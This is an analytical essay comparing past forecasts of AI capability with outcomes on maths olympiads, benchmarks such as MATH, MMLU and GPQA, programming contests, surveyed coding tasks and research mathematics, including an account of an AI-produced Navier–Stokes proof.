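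Epoch AI's preview has the most detailed forecasts from those weeks. It gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold, assuming Google published a result. It gave a 60% chance that at least one LLM would solve three problems, which would mean a bronze or a silver. It gave only a 5% chance that an LLM would either find a creative solution or solve problem 3 or problem 6, which are normally the hardest on each day.

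Google's gold came from an LLM instead of AlphaProof, and both companies' LLMs solved problem 3. Read literally, the event to which Epoch had given a 5% chance happened. A forecaster who expected the medal could therefore still have been surprised by the kind of system that won it, which a yes-or-no record of AI gold doesn't capture. However, Epoch had used the problem's number as a proxy for its difficulty, and problem 3 was far easier than usual that year.

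### How much the gold medal measured

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued three weeks after the contest that people had learned little about AI's abilities from the medal. It relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. He rated the five solved problems 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15, and the unsolved one 50, a level described as "brutal". An olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. Between 2000, when the ratings begin, and 2025, only one other contest had at least five problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems reached 50.

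AI systems had already solved harder problems than the five. AlphaProof had solved problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, rated 40, and in May Google announced that its Deep Think model had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. Even models already on sale came fairly close. MathArena, a project that tests released models on new contest problems, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the problem rated 25 and earn much of the credit on two others. For each of four attempts, the model wrote 32 solutions and picked the best in a knockout tournament it judged itself, which took a good deal of extra computation.

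The proofs support the same interpretation. Problem 3 was to find how large the values of a function can be if it obeys a certain divisibility rule. Substituting prime numbers into the rule is the obvious thing to try and leads most of the way to the answer. Problem 1, the easiest for humans, was about covering a triangular array of points with lines. Humans can notice that in any large case one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle with the same property, so the solver can work down to the smallest case. The LLMs reached the same step through paragraphs of algebra, apparently because they lacked the spatial intuition to see it. No LLM found the correct number for problem 6, let alone a proof.

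People who thought the result important mostly gave other reasons. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), emphasised how long the problems take. By its estimates, top humans need about 0.1 minutes for a question in GSM8K (school word problems), 1 minute for one in MATH, 10 minutes for one in the AIME (a US qualifying exam) and 100 minutes for an IMO problem. Olympiad proofs also run to several pages, and no program can mark them unless they are written in a formal language. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, OpenAI's team used general-purpose training methods for tasks that are hard to verify, and its model recognised that it could not solve problem 6.

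Epoch AI accepts much of this. Each experimental model could submit only one proof per problem, and all five proofs were complete, with no logical gaps. That is a real gain in reliability in work that only an expert can check. The remaining disagreement is about whether the models could do anything new. The ratings seem to support Epoch's view, though six problems are limited evidence.

Epoch's comparison of July 2025 with May 2025 makes the July result less surprising, but it doesn't make the superforecasters' predictions more accurate. The forecasts date from 2021 and 2022, when the best system scored between 7% and 50% on the much easier MATH benchmark. If AI could already solve problems of this difficulty in May 2025, the ability arrived slightly earlier than the medal did, and forecasts of 2030 or 2035 were slightly more wrong.

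The date of the gold-medal milestone depended a good deal on luck. If the contest had included the usual two hard problems, the same models might well have solved only four, which would have been enough for gold in only three of the previous ten years. The milestone would then probably have moved to July 2026. The superforecasters' median would still have been about nine years too late and the experts' about four, but the experts' ratio of elapsed to forecast time would have risen from 0.36 to nearly 0.5. The milestone could also have come earlier. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four problems in 2024, which would have been enough for gold in a year when the human contestants scored lower, although the systems exceeded the time limit. An annual contest with six problems can date an ability only to within about a year either way. That is precise enough to count against a median of 2030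 or 2035, but not to settle whether a forecast of 2026 was too slow.

The July 2025 results showed only that AI's limit lay somewhere between medium and brutal problems. The 2026 contest resolved most of that uncertainty. If the officially graded results stand, two companies' models earned perfect scores within twelve months, which required solving every hard problem. Among human contestants, 7 of 666 earned full marks, compared with 5 of 630 the year before, so the 2026 contest was not obviously easy. This comparison is only rough because humans and AI systems find different problems hard, and it can't show whether the 2026 problems demanded the creativity that Epoch had been looking for.

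Forecasters anticipated AI's progress in olympiad mathematics. In February 2026, Manifold's prediction market *Perfect score achieved by an AI model in the International Math Olympiad* stood at 62%, and one trader found it odd that the price had stayed between 60% and 70% for a year.

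## Exam and science questions

Benchmarks can track an ability more closely than a yearly olympiad, because they contain hundreds or thousands of questions and researchers can test a new model on them as soon as it comes out. Hypermind's forecasters, Metaculus users and the XPT's participants all forecast scores on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, which makes it possible to compare the groups and see whether forecasts improved after the first mistakes.

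### The tests

MATH consists of contest problems for strong American high-school students, and guessing scores close to zero. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence estimated that most college-educated adults would get well under half of the problems right. The dataset's creators tested computer-science undergraduates, who scored between 40% and 90%. The creators noted that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and they thought substantial progress would require better algorithms. One person told Steinhardt's group, which had released MATH, that the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any model.

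Random guessing earns about 25% on MMLU. When MMLU came out in September 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored 44%. Expert level is 89.8%, which corresponds to the 95th percentile of human test-takers in each subject.

QuALITY tests reading comprehension with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Its hard subset contains the questions that people tend to get wrong if they only skim the passage.

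GPQA, released in late 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, all written by specialists. According to the background notes to a forecasting question on the site Mantic, people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes that they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they spent over half an hour on average and could search the web.

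Humanity's Last Exam, from early 2025, is a collection of very hard questions written by experts across many subjects. Neither it nor GPQA existed during the 2021 and 2022 contests, so only later forecasts cover them.

### The first round: June 2022

Hypermind's forecasters had until the end of September 2021 to predict the best scores for the following June:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Error (points) | Where the result fell |
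|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | Far above the 90% interval |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | Above the 90% interval |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Upper part of the interval |
| CIFAR-10 with altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Lower part of the interval |

If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see two or more results outside 90% intervals about 5% of the time, so that alone would be only mildly suspicious. The size of the MATH error is much harder to explain as bad luck, because the forecasters had thought any score above 20% extremely unlikely.

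The MATH forecast was too low only because of a paper that came out on the last eligible day, but the MMLU forecast would have been too low even with an earlier deadline. Google DeepMind's model Gopher scored 60.0% on MMLU in December 2021, about ten weeks after the forecasts closed, passing the median forecast for June 2022 more than six months early. Its successor, Chinchilla, reached 67.5% in March 2022.

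Progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, which tested systems on CIFAR-10 images altered to fool them. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI's capabilities were advancing quickly while its safety properties were not. A single result within the forecasters' interval is weak evidence for that, but it does show that forecasters didn't underestimate progress in every area of AI.

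Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be, which may explain some of the large miss on MMLU but very little of the one on MATH. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who took part, reviewed his predictions and thought it 90% likely that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile if he had been free to draw any distribution. For MMLU, he gave a 40% chance that the result would then have fallen inside his 90% interval. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to forecast MATH for 2026, with no limit on width. The score that AI reached in June 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for four years later.

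Steinhardt would have done worse than Hypermind's forecasters. In 2021 he was astonished that their median for June 2025 was as high as 52%, and doubted that his own range would have reached 50%. AI came within two percentage points of that median three years early. He suspects that most machine-learning researchers would have been even further off, but none had registered a forecast that could confirm this.

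### The second round: June 2023

To find out whether researchers could do better, Steinhardt asked them to put numbers on the next year's scores, and published his own on 17 July 2022. He explains in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022) that they came from a one-hour exercise with his research group. For MATH the group combined several estimates:

- *The trend.* The best score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, which would lead to 85% by June 2023. Progress on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first big jump, so he assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%.
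- *Known improvements.* Minerva answered each problem many times and submitted the most common answer. A better way of choosing among its answers, more training and better prompting looked likely to add about 21 points, which also gave 71%.
- *No progress.* He put a 12% chance on nobody making a significant advance, for instance because no laboratory tried.

His first median was 71%. He raised it to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus median was 74%, so his forecast and the site's are not fully independent. His median for MMLU was 82%.

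The results were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, the latter from GPT-4. He reports in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* that these fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, so he had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. His reasoning also mostly held up, although he had forgotten that later models would be trained on more data as well as being larger.

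The paper that reported 69.6% on MATH also described a way of picking the best of many solutions that added about 10 points, but the rules excluded this method because its training had used forbidden data. Counting it would have moved the result from the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast to roughly the 68th, which would not have changed the verdict. The ruling matters because Steinhardt was both a forecaster and the judge of ambiguous cases, an arrangement he called a bit sketchy.

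Metaculus users did about as well as he did, and he judges them slightly better. Their MATH question, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (Metaculus, 2022), opened on 4 July, days after Minerva's release. The forecast got worse over the following year. The final median for June 2023 was 76.3% and the lower quartile was 70.7%, so the result was just below the forecasters' 50% range. The final median for MMLU was 86.6% (Metaculus, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*), which was almost exactly right, but GPT-4's score had been public since March, so there was little left to predict.

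Hypermind's forecasters improved on MATH and got worse on MMLU. In mid-July 2022 their median for MATH was 64.1%, and the result fell within their range. Their median for MMLU was 72.5%, and the result was far above anything they considered likely. Steinhardt had warned that the MMLU forecast looked too low. Chinchilla had the best overall MMLU score, but Minerva was much better on the science and mathematics subjects, and a model with both strengths would already have scored about 74.2%. Forecasters had four more weeks to respond to the warning. A commenter wondered whether some of the forecasts were left over from 2021, which would make the Hypermind result partly a failure to update.

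### The XPT's forecasts for 2024

The XPT's participants forecast AI's 2024 scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY about two years ahead. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave the results that AI achieved a probability of 9.3% on MATH, 7.2% on MMLU and 20.1% on QuALITY. Domain experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

These are presumably the probabilities of a score *at least* that high, since any exact score would have received a much lower probability. The experts' median forecast for MATH was 80% and their 95th percentile was 95%. Linear interpolation between those points matches a 21.4% chance to a score of nearly 90%, which is plausible for 2024. If this reading is right, the results fell at about the superforecasters' 91st, 93rd and 80th percentiles and the experts' 79th, 75th and 57th.

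Both groups' forecasts were too low on all three benchmarks, but every result fell within both groups' 90% intervals. The misses were smaller than Steinhardt had reason to expect in 2023, when he used the latest Metaculus forecasts in place of results that did not yet exist. Metaculus users then gave the 2024 MMLU score a 50% chance of passing the superforecasters' 95th percentile and the MATH score a 25% chance, but apparently neither did.

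A calibrated forecaster's probabilities for scores at least as high as the actual results should average about 50% over many questions. The superforecasters' probabilities for these three questions averaged 12%. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would have an average that low less than 1% of the time. The experts' probabilities averaged 30%, and a calibrated forecaster would have an average that low about 12% of the time. But the questions were not independent, because progress in large language models raised all three scores. The superforecasters' average is therefore weaker evidence of poor calibration than the 1% figure suggests, and the experts' average could easily be due to chance. Across all of the tournament's resolved questions, including those unrelated to AI, the two groups were about equally accurate.

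One forecast on QuALITY was too high. Metaculus' *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (2022) resolved at 69.7 for January 2025, on a scale that penalises wrong answers. The last median was 80.6 and the lower quartile was 71.4. This is consistent with the XPT result, because the XPT's forecasts date from 2022, while the last Metaculus median reflected two more years of rapid progress elsewhere. The score may have been low because nobody had run the newest models on the test and reported the result, in which case 69.7 understates what AI could do.

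### Did the errors shrink?

The next table shows where each result fell in each group's forecast. Numbers above 50 mean that AI scored higher than the group's median.

| Forecasters | Forecast made | Target date | MATH | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | Aug.–Sept. 2021 | June 2022 | above 95th | above 95th | not asked |
| Hypermind | by Aug. 2022 | June 2023 | inside the range | far above the range | not asked |
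| Steinhardt | July 2022 | June 2023 | 41st | 66th | not asked |
| Metaculus | July 2022 | June 2023 | close to Steinhardt's | close to Steinhardt's | not compared |
| XPT superforecasters | by Oct. 2022 | 2024 | 91st | 93rd | 80th |
| XPT experts | by Oct. 2022 | 2024 | 79th | 75th | 57th |

Hypermind is the only group with results from both years. Its error on MATH fell from 37.6 points in the first round to 5.5 in the second, based on its July 2022 medians, while its error on MMLU rose from 10.4 points to 13.9. Both sets of forecasts were made less than a year ahead, so a change in the forecasting period doesn't explain the difference. On MATH, the main change was the starting point. In 2021 the forecasters had expected a score of 21% for June 2023. A year later, Minerva had already scored 50.3%, so they could hardly have repeated an error of that size.

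*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from Steinhardt's rounds that machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters continued to underestimate progress. Little evidence supports the claim about researchers. There is no numerical forecast by a researcher from 2021 for comparison, and the evidence for 2022 is mainly two forecasts by one researcher who had just studied the first year's errors. The XPT's experts did better than its superforecasters, but their forecasts were also below every result. Steinhardt also notes that experts who choose to register forecasts may be better at forecasting than those who don't.

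Longer-range forecasts improved a great deal between 2021 and 2022. In 2021, Hypermind's median forecast for the best MATH score in June 2025 was 52%, with a range of about 40% to 60%. By July 2022, the Metaculus median for the same date was 88%. The best score had already reached 94.8% by the start of 2025, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021). Compared with that score, the median forecast's shortfall fell from 43 percentage points to 7.

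Some of that improvement is an artefact of the scale, because a forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low. Near the top of the scale, the share of questions that AI gets wrong is a better measure. The 2021 forecast implied that AI would get 48% wrong and the 2022 forecast implied 12%, but AI was getting about 5% wrong six months before the forecast date. Even the 2022 forecast expected more than twice as many mistakes as AI made.

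A similar problem affects any forecast of the best score in 2024 or later, because it began to matter whether models could use tools. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own programs. Commenters on Steinhardt's results disagreed about whether to count the score. One, who had helped collect the human scores, argued against counting it because the people tested had no calculators and a short program can solve some contest problems by trying every possible answer. Another replied that the wording of the Metaculus question did not rule it out.

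### GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA is a much poorer test of foresight, although AI's progress on it was at least as fast. None of the 2021 to 2023 exercises covered it, and there seems to be no public forecast from the time of its release. In March 2024, about four months after the release, romeodean (2024) asked Metaculus users *What will be the best score on the GPQA benchmark before 2025*. The final median of 31 forecasters was 87.6% and the result was 87.7%, but by then the forecasters had nine months of new results to draw on.

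AI passed the human experts in September 2024, when OpenAI reported that its model o1 had outscored people with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA questions. The date could be earlier if one uses the original human score of 65% rather than the corrected 74%, though neither figure is for the Diamond subset. By the end of the year, AI had scored well above both. Metaculus users' median forecasts for the best Diamond score were 92.8% for 2025 and 98.1% for 2026, which would leave almost no room to measure further progress.

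Forecasts of the best AI score on Humanity's Last Exam fell as more people took part. Metaculus' *What will be the best score by an AI* (2025) opened in March 2025 and concerned the best score before 2026. According to Metaculus, the median was 64.6% with 14 forecasters and 51.9% with 54, by which point the upper quartile had fallen below the earlier median. The first median was therefore the view of a small group, not of forecasters in general. Either the newcomers were more cautious or the early forecasters lost confidence as the year went on.

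Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a better idea of how accurate one-year forecasts were by then. It compares a survey's median forecasts with the results on other benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The median was 12.6 points too low on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, 20 points too low on a set of cybersecurity problems, and about 7 points too high on a benchmark of real software repairs. Some respondents had an advantage on FrontierMath because OpenAI announced during the survey that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to 24%.

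## Programming contests and coding tasks

In programming contests, a computer grades each submitted program by running it on hidden test cases and awarding points if its answers are right. This removes most of the disputes over grading that arise with olympiad proofs. It also lets a developer rerun an old contest under nearly the original rules, so an AI can reach a gold-medal score on last year's problems months before it does so in a live contest.

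### From mid-table to first place

Forecasters in 2022 would have started from AlphaCode, which DeepMind announced that February. In simulated entries to ten contests on Codeforces, a website that hosts open programming contests, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54%, slightly below the middle. It generated up to a million candidate programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the published examples, and submitted at most ten of the rest.

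The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) has a much stronger field because each country selects its best school-age programmers. Only about one contestant in twelve wins gold. In September 2024 OpenAI reported results for a version of its o1 model trained for programming. Under the contestants' rules, which allow 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points out of 600 at that year's IOI, about the middle of the field. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, just above the gold threshold.

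A later OpenAI model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems within the normal limit of 50 submissions. It also reached a Codeforces rating of about 2,700, higher than 99.8% of the site's contestants. OpenAI published both results in February 2025. That August the company entered the IOI's online track for AI systems, followed the same time and submission limits as the 330 human contestants, and outscored all but five of them.

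At the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three university students have five hours to solve twelve problems. In September 2025 OpenAI's models solved all twelve and Google's Gemini solved ten, while the best human team solved eleven. GPT-5, which was already public, produced eleven of OpenAI's solutions, but an unreleased model chose which ones to submit and solved the hardest problem. Requiring the model to be public would therefore have made less difference here than at the mathematical olympiad, where both gold-medal models were private.

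### The Metaculus question

qumeric's Metaculus question about an IOI gold opened seven months after AlphaCode. Its resolution date, 3 February 2025, is also the date of OpenAI's paper on o3's contest results. The paper is very probably what settled the question, although the IOI problems had been public for five months by then. The last median forecast was 28 November 2025, and its error depends on which result counts:

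| What counts as gold | Date | How much earlier than the last median |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-level score on the 2024 problems, with 10,000 submissions each | September 2024 | 14 months |
| Gold-level score on the 2024 problems, with 50 submissions each | 3 February 2025 | 10 months |
| Gold-level score in a live contest | August 2025 | 3 to 4 months |

If only a live contest could count, the error is smaller than even the last row shows. The IOI takes place once a year, so a forecaster who read the question that way would have had to put all their probability on the contest dates. A median in late November falls between the 2025 and 2026 contests, which implies roughly a 50% chance of gold by the 2025 contest. The August result would not have surprised someone with that forecast. Much of the ten-month error may therefore come from a disagreement about the rules rather than a mistake about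 AI.

The forecast from the question's first days would be a fairer test of what people foresaw in 2022. Metaculus bases one of its scores on the forecast from 15 September 2022, two days after the question opened. By the end, forecasters could take o1's results into account, but only 41 people ever forecast on the question, and some of them may not have updated their forecasts for a long time.

No well-known forecast from 2021 to 2023 gave a date for the ICPC result. The result makes it less likely that easy problems explain the IOI gold, because the ICPC followed within weeks with different problems and AI did even better there.

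### Coding tasks in the researcher surveys

Contest problems are short and precisely stated, unlike most software work. The ESPAI's coding tasks are closer to ordinary jobs, but it is harder to tell when AI can do them because no judge announces a result. Grace and colleagues give the full wording of each task.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Probably feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
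| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 or 2027 | about 2025 | 2021 |
| Fine-tune a language model unaided | not asked | not asked | 2028 or earlier | 2023 to 2024 |
| Build a payment site from scratch | not asked | not asked | 2028 or earlier | 2024 to 2025 |
| Find and patch a security flaw | not asked | not asked | by 2033 | 2025 |

The survey columns show the year by which respondents gave the task a 50% chance of being feasible. The dates in the last column are judgements, and each is open to doubt.

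The question on simple Python code requires a system to write concise, readable code for simple algorithms such as quicksort, a standard method of sorting a list. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander judged that AI had done this by 2021, when OpenAI released its coding model Codex. The main objection is that Codex had learned from public code, which contains many quicksort programs, while the question describes a system "given only" a definition of a sorted list and several examples of lists undergoing quicksort.

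But "given" more naturally refers to what the user supplies when setting the task. AI Impacts generally said so when it wanted to restrict the training data, as in a task about sorting lists "much larger than in any training set used". If "given" also covers training data, the task might still be open, because every large language model has quicksort in its training data and a laboratory would have to train one without it.

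The two dates for 2022 differ because Alexander uses the median answer, which gives 2025, while AI Impacts averages the fitted curves, which gives about 2027. For a task expected this soon, the average depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curves, because half of the respondents gave no probability for any date less than ten years away.

**Fine-tuning a language model.** Starting from a one-sentence instruction, the system must download an open-source language model and fine-tune it (train it further) so that its score improves by any amount on one benchmark chosen in advance. Standard software libraries reduce the job to a short script, which GPT-4 could write in 2023. The task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do all of it within a year. That was probably already true when respondents answered in October 2023. Nobody seems to have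 recorded a first demonstration on these exact terms, so this date is inferred from the question's definition of "feasible".

The payment site task gives a system specifications and requires it to build the front end, the back end and secure payment handling without further help. Coding agents, which write, run and correct programs across many files, became widely available in 2025. Payment companies also supply ready-made components for the most sensitive part.

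AI may not have been reliable enough at building a payment site for the task to count as feasible in early 2026. The research organisation METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. For an 80% success rate, the figure was 1.5 hours in April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. A professional might need a day or more to build a payment site. Such sites are unusually standard, so AI should do better on them than on a typical task of that length. Even so, a judge who required four successes in five could say that the task was not yet feasible. Depending on the standard used, the date forecast by the 2023 respondents was either roughly right or up to about four years too late.

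Another task requires AI to discover a security flaw in a popular open-source project, one that more than 100,000 people use, and then to fix it. Of the coding tasks that survey respondents expected to become feasible within ten years, they put this one last. In August 2025, at the final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found and patched real flaws in widely used open-source software. The systems combined language models with conventional bug-finding tools, which the survey question allows. The forecast looks about eight years too late, the largest error on any of the coding tasks.

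### Did respondents date tasks that AI had already done?

The Python task is part of a broader criticism of the 2022 survey. In 2023, Alexander reviewed its 32 tasks and found that AI had achieved nine of them, all earlier than the respondents' median dates. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being achieved by then.

By Alexander's dates, AI had already done three of the nine tasks before the 2022 survey. In 2019 it could play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, and in 2021 it could sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes and write simple Python code. Respondents predicted 2027 for the poker task and 2025 for the other two. Alexander credits ChatGPT, which came out less than four months after the survey closed, with five more of the 32 tasks. Respondents had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

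The count of nine early and none late is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it sounds, because no task could have been late when Alexander was writing in 2023. The earliest median date for any task was 2024, so any task that AI had already achieved was early.

The eight very early tasks are better evidence. If respondents were calibrated and the 32 tasks were independent, about three would arrive by the dates to which respondents had given a 10% chance. Eight or more would do so only about 1% of the time. Without the three tasks that predate the survey, at least five of the remaining 29 arrived that early, which could happen up to 16% of the time. This calculation understates the evidence against the respondents in one way, because most of their 10% dates probably still lay ahead in 2023, and overstates it in another, because the tasks were not independent and a single system accounts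 for most of the early arrivals.

The forecasts for the three tasks that AI had achieved before the survey may reflect the questionnaire's wording more than the respondents' knowledge. Grace and colleagues included every task from 2016, whether or not they thought AI had already achieved it, so that the surveys would be comparable. A few respondents answered zero, but someone asked how many years it will be until AI can write a sorting program may reasonably assume that it can't yet, and imagine a harder version of the task.

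Alexander checks this explanation against the ChatGPT tasks. AI had not achieved them when people answered, so they were not trick questions, yet respondents still predicted they were years away. This is a good argument, but it depends on generous grading. Two of the five tasks appear to involve answering "easily Googleable" questions better than an expert, using answers found on the internet. ChatGPT could not search the web when it launched, and it often made up facts. A laboratory could probably have added a search tool within a year, so the tasks may still have been feasible. But a respondent who expected them to take a few years was less wrong than ChatGPT's release date suggests.

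Respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% date of about 2025 for writing simple Python code, sooner than for any other task. Among those asked to name years, the expected time had fallen by about two and a half years since 2022, but the confidence interval included no change. By that October, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already been writing simple programs for months. Most machine-learning researchers had very likely noticed, so ignorance of recent progress can't easily explain the 2025 date. More likely, many respondents imagined a harder task or answered without much thought.

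Alexander suspects that respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the current date. Between 2016 and 2022 the typical task's expected date moved three years later, about half the six-year shift that this explanation would predict. The Python task doesn't fit the pattern well, because its expected date moved one year earlier. Respondents seem to have noticed that AI was getting better at programming, but not that it could already do this task.

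This makes the coding tasks weaker evidence that researchers believed progress would be slow. But if respondents could be wrong by several years about a task they could have tried themselves that afternoon, their answers in the same survey about the date of HLMI, when machines outperform humans at everything, deserve less trust.

### Forecasts on harder problems

Later forecasts predicted scores that are easy to check. LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark built from Codeforces, IOI and ICPC problems, sorted by difficulty. When it came out in June 2025, no model without outside tools solved any of its hard problems on the first attempt. The median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel was that AI would reach 14% on the hard problems, but it reached 33%. By contrast, the median forecast in AI Digest's 2025 survey, which Epoch AI analysed, was too high for the software-repair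 benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The forecast was 88%, and the best score was 81%.

For longer tasks, the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026 concern the METR measure at an 80% success rate:

| Group | Longest task at the end of 2026 | Year in which AI reaches eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The experts' two answers imply a sharp slowdown. An increase from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to 3.4 hours in December is a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight hours around September 2027. If it takes until 2030, each doubling after 2026 must take well over two years. Experts could have reasons to expect this, such as limits on computing power, but they may also have extrapolated the trend for a few months and then fallen back on a round number.

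The superforecasters' answers imply a milder slowdown. They were also more optimistic than the experts about eight-hour tasks. In 2022, by contrast, their forecast date for an AI winning gold at the mathematical olympiad was five years later than the experts'. METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results on 8 May, towards the end of the survey, so anyone who answered before then was relying on older results.

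## Research mathematics

Respondents to the 2023 ESPAI expected research mathematics to take AI longer than anything else on the list of 39 tasks. Grace and colleagues report that, in the combined forecast, AI had a 50% chance of being able to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals within 22 years of October 2023 (by 2045), and to solve a long-standing unsolved problem within 27 years (by 2050). The equivalent figures were 17 years for wiring a new house and 19 years for researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper.

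The question's examples of long-standing problems were the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million since 2000. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Between September and November, AI companies and mathematicians working with their models claimed to have solved two more and half of another.

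### What the respondents forecast

The first task requires AI to routinely think up theorems as well as prove them. For the second, AI must solve one problem from a list of unsolved problems "without more input from humans".

AI Impacts had also asked about publishable theorems in its 2022 survey. Forecasts shifted by an average of one year between the two surveys, with a standard deviation of two years, so the 2022 forecast for theorems was probably within a few years of 2045. The question about long-standing problems seems to have been new in 2023.

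How surprising an early success would be depends on the spread of the forecast as well as its median. The HLMI forecast gives a rough idea. Respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, and such machines could presumably prove publishable theorems too. If their forecasts were consistent, they would have given the theorem task at least a 10% chance by 2027, so a success in late 2026 would be no more surprising than a roughly one-in-ten event.

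But the answers were inconsistent. The 50% date for HLMI was three years before the 50% date for solving a long-standing problem, even though HLMI ought to make solving one possible. Any percentile for a date as early as 2026 would also mostly reflect the curve AI Impacts fitted.

### FrontierMath and the Erdős problems

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in late 2024. Mathematicians wrote its problems, and each has a definite answer, such as a number, that a program can check. At first, the best models solved about 2% of them. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, and the best score was about 5%. In June 2026 it published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after addressing errors in 42% of the problems across the benchmark. That September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier, then solved the one remaining problem that had defeated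 every AI. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The corrections account for little of the rise, although the two scores are not on the same scale. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, a score of 5% on the full set would equal only about 9% on the rest.

Solving FrontierMath problems doesn't satisfy either ESPAI task, because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers and a model can reach the right number without proving anything. Nobody forecast FrontierMath scores from 2021 to 2023, because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

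The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, which a website now lists. In October 2025 OpenAI celebrated GPT-5's solutions to ten of them, but all ten turned out to be in the literature already, according to Internazionale's *L’ipotesi di Riemann e le ia per la matematica* (2026). The model had found papers that the site's maintainer didn't know about, which was useful but showed skill at searching rather than proving. The site marks a problem as open if its maintainer knows of no solution, and some of the problems have received very little attention, so the number of Erdős problems solved is weak evidence of AI's ability to produce theorems for top journals.

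Opinion changed quickly after that. On 4 March 2026 Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University wrote that AI could now prove research theorems.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. The prize problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time (a "blow-up"). The official problem has four versions, and proving any one solves it. A proof of version A or B would show that flows stay smooth, while a proof of C or D would show that they can break down, with a smooth outside force allowed to act on the fluid.

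OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, announced that an unreleased model had proved versions C and D of the problem. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches. It speeds up as it shrinks, but its energy stays finite. The terms in the equations grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the outside force remains smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) commented that the result, if it held up, would be by a significant margin the most important proof that an AI model had found.

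OpenAI's staff steered the work. They began by giving groups of AI agents every open Millennium problem and some supposedly easier ones. About 100 agents resolved one of the easier ones, a blow-up question about the Euler equations (the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity), in around 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They encouraged different groups to try different approaches, used the coding agent Codex to pass the best ideas between groups, and switched to a newer version of the model partway through. The successful group, of about 10,000 agents, finished 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check a version in the formal language Lean.

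Other people's work may also have helped. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026) that everyone expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related questions. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours of their success, and knowing that somebody has solved a problem is a useful hint.

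Buckmaster and Alpöge had also been putting their drafts into Codex. According to the statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

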